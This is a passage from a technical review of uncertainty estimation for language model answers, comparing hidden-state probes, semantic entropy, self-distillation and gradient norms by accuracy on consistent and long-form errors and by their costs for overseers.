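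The next choice is which layer and token to take the hidden state from. Researchers often use the last token of the prompt or the last token of the answer, but they can also average over all the tokens. Using the prompt's last token gives a score before the model has written anything, so the score can't reflect what the model goes on to write. Researchers usually try several layers and keep the one that works best on a set of validation questions.

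The probe itself is usually a logistic regression. If $h$ is the hidden state, the estimated probability of an error is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

In Llama 3 8B, $h$ contains 4,096 numbers, so $w$ contains 4,096 weights. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to give high probabilities to answers labelled wrong and low probabilities to the rest, with a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting. The finished probe takes almost no extra compute to run, because the model has already computed $h$.

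Finally, the overseer sets a threshold using held-out answers. If staff can check 5% of answers, the threshold is the score that 5% of the held-out answers exceed. The overseer needs to reset it if the mix of tasks changes.

Srey and colleagues varied these choices one at a time on seven question sets. More complex networks added little when the probe used hidden states, and they generally did worse on new question sets. Most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labelled examples, so a small labelled set can be enough to train a probe. Adding token probabilities to the hidden states reliably helped. Asking the model for a one-sentence explanation tended to make its errors harder to detect than asking for the answer alone.

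A probe can look better than it is when examples built from the same source item appear in both the training and test data. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that this flaw inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model. The remedy was to keep everything belonging to a question in either the training set or the test set.

### Semantic entropy probes

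A semantic entropy probe is trained to predict how much a model's sampled answers would disagree. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Semantic Entropy Probes* to avoid having to sample extra answers at the time of use. For each training question, they saved a hidden state from the model's greedy answer, then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and computed their discrete semantic entropy. They split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the threshold that made the values within each group as similar as possible, and fitted a logistic regression to predict these labels from the hidden states. Training doesn't require the correct answers, so any set of questions can be used.

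Kossen and colleagues tested the probes on four question sets, using models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families. For short answers, the probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They did nearly as well when applied to the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer. For longer answers, middle layers often worked best, perhaps because the last layers mostly carry information about the next word.

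In another test, the researchers paired each trivia question with a passage from which Llama 2 7B could work out the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores fell too, although its training had included no passages. This suggests the probe was responding to more than the question's topic or form.

On question sets like those used in training, semantic entropy probes and probes trained on correctness were about equally good at identifying errors. On new question sets, the semantic entropy probes' AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher. Kossen and colleagues suggest this is because disagreement among sampled answers is a property of the model itself, while correctness depends on facts outside it. They also suggest that a correctness probe may learn which topics in its training data the model is bad at, which doesn't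 help on new topics. Neither kind of probe identified errors as well as sampling several answers did.

The choice of training target matters most for consistent errors. A semantic entropy probe learns to treat them as safe because their entropy is low, whereas a correctness probe is trained with them labelled as errors and might learn to recognise similar ones.

### Semantic self-distillation

A semantic entropy probe reduces the model's possible answers to one number. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network to predict the whole distribution of meanings. For each of 4,000 training questions, they sampled 32 answers at a temperature of 1, used an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector $z$, and compressed each vector to 16 numbers.

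The small network, called the student, receives only the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the prompt. It predicts a mixture of $K$ bell-shaped clusters in the space of meanings:

$$q(z \mid h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(h)\, \mathcal{N}\big(z;\, \mu_k(h),\, \sigma_k^2(h)\big)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of a cluster, $\sigma_k$ its width in each direction and $\pi_k$ its share of the probability. Training adjusts the student to make the 32 sampled answers as probable as possible under $q$. The student should predict one narrow cluster for a question the model answers the same way each time, and several clusters or a wide one for a question that produces many different answers.

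The student's uncertainty score for a new question is the Rényi entropy of order 2, $-\ln \int q(z \mid h)^2 \, dz$, which measures how spread out its prediction is. The score has an exact formula for this kind of mixture, so it requires no sampling. For separate groups, the formula is $-\ln \sum_c p_c^2$. It gives $-\ln 0.46 \approx 0.78$ for the ten answers about the company, which are split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 2.30 for ten different answers.

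Phillips and colleagues compared the method with others on seven models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average AUROC for identifying wrong answers to trivia questions and to exam questions from many subjects.

| Method | Needed for each new question | Training labels | Trivia | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 samples | none | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Correctness probe | one pass | right or wrong | 0.77 | 0.68 |
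| Semantic entropy probe | one pass | entropy of samples | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic self-distillation | one pass | sampled answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |

If the aim is only to rank answers by risk, a simple correctness probe is better. The student did about as well as measuring the spread of the 32 answer vectors directly, which scored 0.70 and 0.65. The student may have an advantage when a model always gives the same answer. The spread is then zero, but the student's estimate also depends on what it learned from similar questions, so it can still rank some of these cases as riskier.

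The predicted distribution can also score a particular answer by how probable it is. This score detected answers that belonged to a different question, with an AUROC of at least 0.89 for every model. It was much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.62. The student apparently learns more about what kind of answer a question needs than about which answer is true. How well a student's scores followed the spread of real samples varied between models, so Phillips and colleagues advise checking this on separate data before using a student.

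### Gradient norms

Another approach estimates how much the answer's probability depends on the model's exact parameter values. Training produces one set of parameters, $\theta^*$, but others would have fitted the training data about as well. If these would give the answer very different probabilities, the training data did not determine how probable the answer should be. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty epistemic, meaning that more data could reduce it.

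Comparing many trained models would be far too expensive, so Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, approximate the comparison from a single model. Let $g$ be the gradient, a list of how fast the answer's probability $p$ changes as each parameter changes. For small changes in the parameters,

$$p(\theta) \approx p(\theta^*) + g^\top(\theta - \theta^*), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[p] \approx g^\top \mathrm{Cov}[\theta]\, g$$

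The covariance matrix $\mathrm{Cov}[\theta]$ describes which parameter values remain plausible after training. It is enormous, and estimating it requires training data that developers rarely release. Grünefeld and colleagues assume that all parameters are equally uncertain and independent of each other, so the matrix becomes a constant times the identity. Ignoring the constant leaves $\lVert g \rVert^2$, the squared length of the gradient.

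This equal-uncertainty assumption is crude, but they argue that the alternatives can be worse. Estimating the matrix from substitute data makes the model look too certain about the topics those data cover. In a test on a small text classifier whose training data they had, the equal-uncertainty assumption preserved the ranking of cases better than estimates from any single topic did.

Computing $g$ takes one backward pass, the calculation used in training to find how each parameter affects the output. For an answer of several tokens, $p$ is the average token probability, so one backward pass is still enough. The method also computes $p(1-p)$ from each token's own probability and averages the results to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that more training data would not remove. A token adds most to this average when its probability is 0.5.

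Scoring an answer with this gradient method was 46 to 107 times faster than with the baselines: entropy over sampled answers, semantic entropy, and a version of P(True) that first samples alternatives. The timings exclude generating the original answer, which every method needs. Suppose generating the answer takes one second, scoring it by sampling takes ten, and scoring it by gradient takes 0.1. The scoring is then 100 times faster, but the whole process is only ten times faster (1.1 seconds instead of 11). The comparison doesn't cover plain P(True), which needs no samples.

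The accuracy results are less impressive. Averaged over four language models, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.61 on trivia questions, compared with 0.69 for P(True). On questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.55 for P(True). Most of the combined score's performance came from $p(1-p)$, which scored 0.60 on both sets without any backward pass. The gradient alone scored 0.52 on the trivia questions and 0.55 on the misconception questions. Semantic entropy scored only 0.55 on the trivia questions, far below its results in other studies, so beating it here is weak evidence that the combined score works well.

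Gradient norms are also hard to compare between models, because each model has its own unknown constant. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on the scores from three models and tested it on the fourth, the classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that the results vary too much to judge individual answers reliably.

### What has a probe learned?

A probe with a high AUROC may be detecting how familiar the subject is, how hard the question is, or a surface cue such as the form of the question, rather than truth. Any of these can correlate with errors in the training data but not in other data.

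In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well a detector can predict a model's errors from the question alone. They trained a classifier to predict Llama 3 8B's errors from the output of a separate text encoder with 23 million parameters. The encoder had no access to Llama's hidden states and was too small to store many facts, but the classifier reached an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question sets. It could learn, for example, that Llama was weaker on some topics, or that yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by guessing.

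On one of the sets, a probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.89 and the classifier given only the question scored 0.83. When the test questions came from topics absent from training, the probe's score fell to 0.70 and the classifier's to 0.58. Most of the probe's performance on the original set could therefore have come from the question, though the hidden states added something.

Familiarity is a more serious problem because it can make a wrong answer look safe. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use that association to answer correctly that he studied there, or wrongly that he was born there. To identify such errors, they blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the point where the model answers. They classified an error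 as driven by association if blocking changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer.

A probe on Llama 3 8B's last hidden state distinguished errors driven by association from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.93 for other errors. Token probability scored 0.49 for errors driven by association and 0.86 for the others. The number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page did about as well, at 0.48 and 0.87. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has stored, not whether the result is true. Errors driven by association were also more common for well-known subjects, which users probably ask about most.

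One way to rule out question difficulty as the source of an uncertainty signal is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Kirin did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, excluding cases where the model had already stated an answer. Across different puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.76, but on a second set, token probabilities and simple facts about the puzzle did about as well. When one of two attempts at the same puzzle was right and the other wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. There were only 73 such pairs, and a language model trained on the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the signal was visible in the text.

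Kadavath and colleagues used a different control. They trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, and then compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different data. If the models had learned only how hard questions are in general, each should have predicted the other's results as well as its own. Each model was slightly better at predicting its own results.

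A fuller test would separate the possible explanations. It would measure familiarity by the probability the model assigns to the question's text, as in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), and difficulty by how often other models get the question wrong. It would then use pairs of right and wrong answers in which one factor favors the wrong answer and the others are equal. The table gives the AUROC to expect if the probe has learned only one thing.

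| Right answers compared with wrong answers | Truth | Familiarity | Difficulty | Surface cue in question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | above 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right on unfamiliar subjects, wrong on familiar ones | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right on hard questions, wrong on easy ones | above 0.5 | 0.5 | below 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right where the cue suggests an error, wrong where it doesn't | above 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | below 0.5 |

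For example, if most yes-or-no questions in the training data had correct answers, the last row would compare wrong answers to yes-or-no questions with right answers to open ones. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes a similar test of probes that predict which capabilities a request needs. Misleading wording lowered the accuracy of a probe on Llama 3.1 8B from 94% to 60%, and that of a classifier that only counted words from 83% to 39%. The probe had therefore learned more than vocabulary.

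Probes that read only the prompt can't pass the same-question test, because the hidden state is identical for every answer to that prompt. For probes that read the answer, the researcher should also score each pair by token probability and with a separate model given only the text. If either method does as well as the probe, reading the hidden states offers no gain over a simpler method. The pairs should include consistent errors, matched with correct answers to other questions, because a probe that has only learned which answers the model tends to give would rank those errors as safe.

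## Which estimates find more errors in single answers

On short answers from small models, single-pass and multi-sample estimates perform similarly. Phillips and colleagues found that semantic entropy did slightly better than a correctness probe on trivia and slightly worse on exam questions. The gap is wider on long answers. These mix true and false claims, so a reviewer needs to know which claims to check.

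### Long answers

In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) had five open models with 3 to 405 billion parameters write passages of up to 512 tokens. GPT-4o-mini split each passage into single claims and rewrote each claim to make sense on its own. The researchers fed each claim back into a model and trained a probe on the hidden state at the claim's last token. The labels came from automatic fact-checkers that search the web or Wikipedia for evidence. They trained each probe on 1,508 to 4,469 claims on a range of topics and tested it on 1,587 to 2,138 claims from biographies.

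The AUROC rose with model size, from 0.73 for the smallest Llama model to 0.76 for the largest. The probes did better than semantic entropy, P(True) and a version of SelfCheckGPT that asks the model to check its own claims. They did about as well as methods that sample several whole passages and identify which claims recur. Semantic entropy took so much computation that Han and colleagues ran it on only 20% of the test claims, roughly 320 to 430 per model, so the size of the probes' lead over it is uncertain.

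A probe can also use the hidden states of a different model from the one that wrote the text. When Han and colleagues fed the 405-billion-parameter model's claims into the 8-billion-parameter one, a probe on the smaller model scored 0.77, about the same as the large model's own probe. On claims by GPT-4o-mini, whose hidden states are not public, the probes scored between 0.62 and 0.71. Such a probe must be using the reading model's information about the claim, or the claim's wording, and can't be measuring the writing model's uncertainty. That makes it more like a fact-check than an uncertainty estimate, but an overseer can use it on models that return only text.

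Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, looked for invented names, dates, citations and similar details. They trained probes on about 25,000 answers, most of them long. For the long answers, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each detail as supported or not. The probe scores every token as the model writes, and each detail gets the highest score among its tokens. To compute semantic entropy for a detail, the researchers sampled ten continuations from the text just before it and grouped them by meaning. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

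| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on many topics | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The often-quoted AUROC of 0.90 is for the LoRA probe, which adds small trained changes to the model's weights. These changes can make the model worse. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 preferred the altered model's answers to the original's only 36% of the time. A penalty for departing from the original model fixed this and left the probe's AUROC at 0.89. The linear probe doesn't alter the model, so its 0.87 is the better figure to compare with semantic entropy's 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported details in the long answers, the linear probe catches 65%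 of the invented ones and semantic entropy 39%.

Part of this lead may come from the labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in accurate text, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The same system labelled the training and test answers, so a probe could gain by learning patterns in its labels, including its mistakes. Semantic entropy could not gain this way. The mathematics results help check for this effect, because their labels depended on whether the final answer was correct. The linear probe still led on the 70-billion-parameter model, but the two methods tied at 0.85 on the 8-billion-parameter model.

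### Can an approximation beat the sampling it replaces?

Semantic entropy probes take less compute than sampling, but they can't beat it at predicting measured entropy, because sampling produces the number they are meant to predict. They have also been worse than sampling at finding errors, both in the original tests by Kossen and colleagues and in those by Phillips and colleagues. This may not always hold, since entropy is an imperfect sign of error and a probe's estimates could differ from it in ways that match errors more closely.

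A correctness probe predicts whether an answer is right, while sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, so the probe isn't an approximation of sampling. It also learns from information outside the model, because whoever labelled its training answers looked up the facts. If a model always gives the same wrong date, more samples will only repeat it, but the probe may have learned that similar hidden states tend to come with wrong dates.

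*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) directly tests how much a probe's training target matters, as part of a comparison of 22 methods on Llama 3.3 70B with six datasets. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, two probes trained on correctness scored 0.91. Two probes trained to predict semantic entropy scored 0.62 and 0.67, and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54 with ten samples. A control that used only the text of the answers scored 0.77, so the correctness probes may be relying partly on wording.

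The same correctness probes failed on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that should be based on supplied documents, with scores of 0.46 and 0.47. The best score there was 0.78, for a classifier trained with labels on how much the hidden states varied across ten samples. If that result holds up, labels can help multi-sample methods too. It needs confirmation, because the 0.78 appears in the paper's results table, but the discussion gives 0.57 as the highest score on RAGTruth.

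Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 RAGTruth examples, which may explain why their probes did so badly. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an average of 0.86 across RAGTruth's tasks for linear probes trained on its training set. These probes also use the hidden states of a separate model instead of those of the model that wrote the answer.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Correctness probes have their clearest advantage on consistent errors. How common these are depends on the definition. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) drew three answers to each question and measured how often at least two agreed when all three were wrong. This happened for 59% to 77% of the questions that Qwen2.5 7B got wrong, depending on the question set, and 62% to 67% of those that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong. The rate was only 16% to 30% for Dream 7B, which fills in masked tokens over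 many rounds instead of writing from left to right. The definition by Tan and colleagues, which requires 16 matching answers, would give lower figures.

Post-training seems to make confident errors more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their post-trained versions, all with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Based on their counts, 3% to 4% of the base models' confident answers were wrong, compared with 11% to 26% for the post-trained models. When they resampled the post-trained models' confident errors ten times at a temperature of 0.7, the models gave the same wrong name every time in 68% of cases.

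Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on post-trained ones. The 0.51 probably applies mainly to confident answers, because Obeso and colleagues got 0.81 and 0.91 on trivia answers from two post-trained Llama models. Even so, the result suggests that sampling is least useful for confident answers, which an overseer is most likely to accept without reading.

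Consistent errors also persist as models grow, at least up to the 72 billion parameters that Tan and colleagues tested. They compared how well different estimates detect these errors, using four models and two question sets. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight combinations.

| Estimate | Consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
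| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy's low score follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. They chose errors on which all samples agreed, so the entropy of those errors is close to zero, while some correct answers vary and look riskier. Darshan and colleagues point out the same circularity in their own results, so they kept their two groups of errors fixed and measured variation in ways they had not used to form the groups. Repeated errors were still harder to detect, but the gap in AUROC shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29.

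The AUROC over all errors is the average of the table's two columns, weighted by how common each kind of error is. If 40% of a model's errors are consistent, semantic entropy scores 0.71 and the probe from the other question set scores 0.83. The probe's figure may be too high, because Tan and colleagues trained separate probes for consistent errors and for other errors. A single probe trained on both might do worse on the consistent ones.

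*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that methods based on hidden states also fail on consistent errors, and proposes measuring gradients instead. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that "fail" is too strong, since their probes were less accurate on these errors but stayed well above chance. Huang and colleagues did find that confident wrong answers form inside the network much as right ones do. When they converted each layer's hidden state into a guess at the next token, the guess settled only in the last 15% of the layers for both kinds of answer. But a trained probe can use information that these guesses leave out.

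A second model helps because models tend to make different consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this difference by feeding each answer into a second model, training another probe on that model and combining the two probes' scores. The second model reads the answer once and doesn't have to generate anything. Larger models from a different family worked best as the second model.

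### Probes on unfamiliar data

Probes can score almost perfectly on data like their training data. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three datasets, and a linear probe reached an average AUROC of 0.952. They also built twelve more complex designs to test particular ideas. Eleven could be scored on the same test, and they got between 0.68 and 0.89, but the comparison doesn't cover the best version of every published method. A small neural network trained on the same hidden states as the linear probe only matched its score.

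To explain why such a simple method was enough, Lee and colleagues compared the average hidden state for wrong answers, $\mu_1$, with the average for right answers, $\mu_0$:

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

Scoring each answer only by how far its hidden state lay along the direction $\delta$ gave an AUROC of 0.834. Removing that direction from the hidden states reduced detection to chance. The linear probe did better than $\delta$ alone because it also used smaller differences in the roughly 4,000 other dimensions. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) likewise found linear and non-linear probes within 0.01 of each other in all 12 comparisons.

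But Lee and colleagues gave the models ready-made right and wrong answers. In a small follow-up with 817 questions, the direction learned from those answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself, slightly worse than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a similar drop on HaluEval, another dataset with ready-made answers. Their probe's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Their text-only control scored 0.98 on the ready-made answers, so a detector could do very well there from the text alone. An overseer should therefore give little weight to a probe's score on answers that no model produced in normal use.

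Probes also perform worse on a new dataset. When Lee and colleagues adapted probes on one model with 500 examples from the new dataset, the probes averaged 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained there from the start. The direction $\delta$ had a cosine similarity of about 0.12 between datasets, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.85 between two halves of one dataset with different topics. In the tests by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, a probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it usually ranked wrong answers as safer than right ones. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2024), in *Do Androids Know They’re Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, had already found that probes generalised poorly between tasks, and from errors that people had edited into text to errors that models made.

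Training probes on broader data seems to help them work on new kinds of questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, Han and colleagues trained a probe on varied topics, and its AUROC fell from 0.80 on claims similar to its training data to 0.75 on biographies. A probe trained on biographies fell further, from 0.86 on biographies to 0.71 on varied topics. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe, which had the broadest training data of all, performed no worse on medical questions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one probe trained on every domain in its tests performed about as well as the best specialised probe in each, including on deliberate lies that narrower probes missed.

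Sampling needs no training domain, and in 2024 Kossen and colleagues found that it outperformed correctness probes on unfamiliar questions. But in newer results from Tan and colleagues, a probe trained on one question set and tested on another matched semantic entropy on ordinary errors and easily beat it on consistent ones. Both sets asked for short facts, so the change of domain was mild.

### Choosing an estimate

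If an overseer has a few hundred checked answers from the same kind of task and can read hidden states, a linear correctness probe is usually the best choice. The case for a probe is strongest for long answers, because self-assessment, an alternative that needs no labels, gets much worse as answers get longer. When Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether their own answers contained false details, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on sentences from long answers.

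The training answers should be long too. Probes trained only on short answers did about 0.10 worse on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Training on long answers and testing on short ones lowered performance by less than 0.05. Long answers take more work to label, but the resulting probe can be used on both.

For short answers in a familiar domain, token entropy is worth testing before more elaborate methods. On trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.94, the linear probe 0.92, and semantic entropy 0.91. Obeso and colleagues had removed every question that the model got right only some of the time, so all three scores are higher than they would be in practice.

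Sampling is a reasonable default for short factual answers when the overseer has no labels. It works best if the overseer uses disagreement to choose which answers to check and doesn't treat agreement as evidence that an answer is right. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that several common scores, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones more clearly than right answers from wrong ones. An overseer without labels who worries about consistent errors can ask a second model from a different family the same questions, since it will seldom make the same errors.

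Before trusting an existing probe in a new domain, the overseer should check randomly chosen answers, including some on which all the model's samples agree. A few dozen checked answers could reveal a probe that tends to rank correct answers as more likely to be wrong than actual errors, as the RAGTruth probe did on HaluBench. Telling an AUROC of 0.75 from one of 0.80 would take many hundreds of checked answers.

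## What each method costs and how to combine them

An overseer's choice between methods depends on their accuracy, how much computation, storage and labelled data they need, and how much delay they add. Some methods also need access to the model's internals.

### Computation per token

A model with $N$ parameters performs about $2N$ operations for each token it reads or writes, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. For a 70-billion-parameter model that is $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ operations. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, add a term for attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones. By their estimate, Llama 3.3 70B processes a text of $S$ tokens in about

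$$1.4 \times 10^{11}\, S + 1.3 \times 10^{6}\, S^2$$

operations. At 4,000 tokens the attention term adds less than 4%. At 100,000 tokens, a length that long agent runs can reach, it nearly doubles the total.

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each of the 8,192 numbers in that model's hidden state, or about 16,000 operations per token. The model itself performs over eight million times as many. McKenzie and colleagues report a smaller saving, a factor of about a million, because they compare the probe with separate monitoring models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Their figure leaves out training and the computation that produces the hidden states.

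Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

Operation counts don't include the hardware needed to run a probe alongside a busy model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of a small recurrent probe on a 501-billion-parameter model. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output by only 0.6%, but it ran on an additional GPU, which is probably its main cost.

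### Samples that share a prompt

As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results that it uses for later tokens. Several samples can share these results, so the model only has to process the prompt once. If the prompt has $P$ tokens and each answer has $A$, the model processes $P + (K+1)A$ tokens to produce the original answer and $K$ more samples, compared with $(K+1)(P+A)$ for separate runs. The table shows the totals for ten extra samples.

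| Prompt | Each answer | One answer | Eleven answers, shared prompt | Eleven separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 20 | 4,020 | 4,220 | 44,220 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 48,000 | 88,000 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 4,200 | 44,200 | 46,200 |

For a short answer to a question about a long document, ten extra samples add only 5% to the tokens processed. If the model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, ten extra samples multiply the total by six, or by more than ten if the prompt is short. Resampling only the final answer after one shared chain of reasoning would save money, but any mistake in that reasoning would affect every sample, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the answer is correct.

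Writing a token usually costs more than reading one, because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time. If a written token costs five times as much, the extra samples in the first row add 24% to the cost instead of 5%. The samples can run in parallel, so they need not add much delay.

Semantic entropy also requires comparing the answers. With the grouping method that Farquhar and colleagues used, ten samples take nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ. The comparisons take little compute with a small entailment model and short answers, but a large model that compares long answers could use more compute than the sampling.

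### Repeating an agent's run

Repeated sampling is far more expensive with agents. Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written (all figures in this example are invented). A question with a 1,000-token prompt and a 50-token answer costs a quarter of a cent. Ten more samples add 500 written tokens, half a cent, and a few seconds.

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps. At each step it writes 500 tokens, calls a tool that costs two cents per call, and reads 1,500 tokens of results. The run costs $0.25 for writing, $0.15 for reading and $1.00 for tools, or $1.40 in total. At 12 seconds a step, it takes ten minutes. Three more runs cost $4.20, which is 840 times as much as the ten samples, and they add at least ten minutes even in parallel.

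Stored results save a lot of money within a run. Without them, the agent would reread its whole history at every step, which would take about 2.5 million tokens and cost $5. Stored results save little between runs, because once two runs take different actions, they get different tool outputs and share little text from then on.

Rerunning each of the bank's 5,000 daily runs three times would cost $21,000 a day. If a staff member earns $40 an hour and takes ten minutes to review a run, the same money would pay for 3,150 reviews, enough to cover most of the day's runs. Reruns can also repeat real actions, such as payments.

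An overseer can avoid the tool fees by sampling alternatives for the next action without carrying them out. Sampling ten alternatives at each step would add 250,000 output tokens, or $2.50 per run, about six times the run's original model cost. Matsnev (2026) notes in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that this cost grows with the number of samples times the number of steps, and considers it rarely acceptable for interactive agents. By contrast, a linear probe that scored all 100,000 tokens of the run would perform about 1.6 billion operations, roughly 1% of what a 70-billion-parameter model needs for a single token.

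### Labels, storage and access

Most of a probe's cost comes before anyone uses it. Labeling the training data is cheap if software can check the answers. Han and colleagues found that automatic fact-checking cost about $6.60 per 1,000 claims, two-thirds of it for web searches. At that rate, labeling their largest training set of 4,469 claims would cost about $30.

Agent runs are harder to label. If a person needs half an hour to judge a run, labelling 250 runs takes 125 hours. If only 4% of runs fail, those labels will include about ten failures, which is very few to learn from. Alfano and colleagues avoided human labelling by having a language model label over a million chunks of agent conversations. The model worked through a fixed series of policy questions for each chunk, so even automatic labelling took a lot of computation.

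Probes trained to predict the results of sampling need no labels, but training them requires sampling answers first. Phillips and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 training questions, or 128,000 answers in total. If the probe then replaces 32 samples per question, it saves that many answers over its first 4,000 new questions.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, but that training on long inputs raised the cost more than tenfold. They designed probes that use the highest-scoring parts of a text instead of averaging over all of it, so that a short harmful passage still stands out in a long input. These probes worked better on long inputs even when trained on short ones. An overseer of agents may have the same problem, since a mistake in one step can be a tiny part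 of a run.

Storage costs little for short texts. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 gigabytes of datasets and hidden states for less than $10 a month. But one layer's hidden state takes about 16 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, so a 100,000-token run takes 1.6 gigabytes, and 5,000 such runs a day take 8 terabytes. Saving all 80 layers would take 80 times as much. The overseer can save just the last hidden state of each step, which takes less than a megabyte per run, or only the probe's scores. It can also save the text and recompute the hidden states later, but then the model has to read the run again.

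Access can rule out a method whatever its price. The table sets out what each one requires.

| Method | Extra work for each output | Labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | almost none | none | token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | a few written tokens | none | text |
| P(True) | one short pass | none | token probabilities |
| Correctness probe | about 16,000 operations per token | hundreds or more | hidden states |
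| Semantic entropy, ten samples | ten answers and 9 to 45 comparisons | none | text |
| Rerunning an agent | whole runs and their tool fees | none | text and a usable environment |

Matsnev argues that these requirements leave stated confidence as the only practical option for agents on most commercial interfaces. The discrete version of semantic entropy needs only text, so sampling can also work on these interfaces, although Matsnev lists it as inapplicable. The obstacle to sampling is its price.

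### Published savings and their baselines

The size of a published saving in computation depends on what the researchers compared. Kossen and colleagues say that semantic entropy increases computation five to ten times. This is about right if each sample takes nearly as much computation as the original answer, but it is too high for short answers to long prompts and much too low for long passages. With Farquhar and colleagues' procedure, checking a biography containing seven claims would take 126 new answers.

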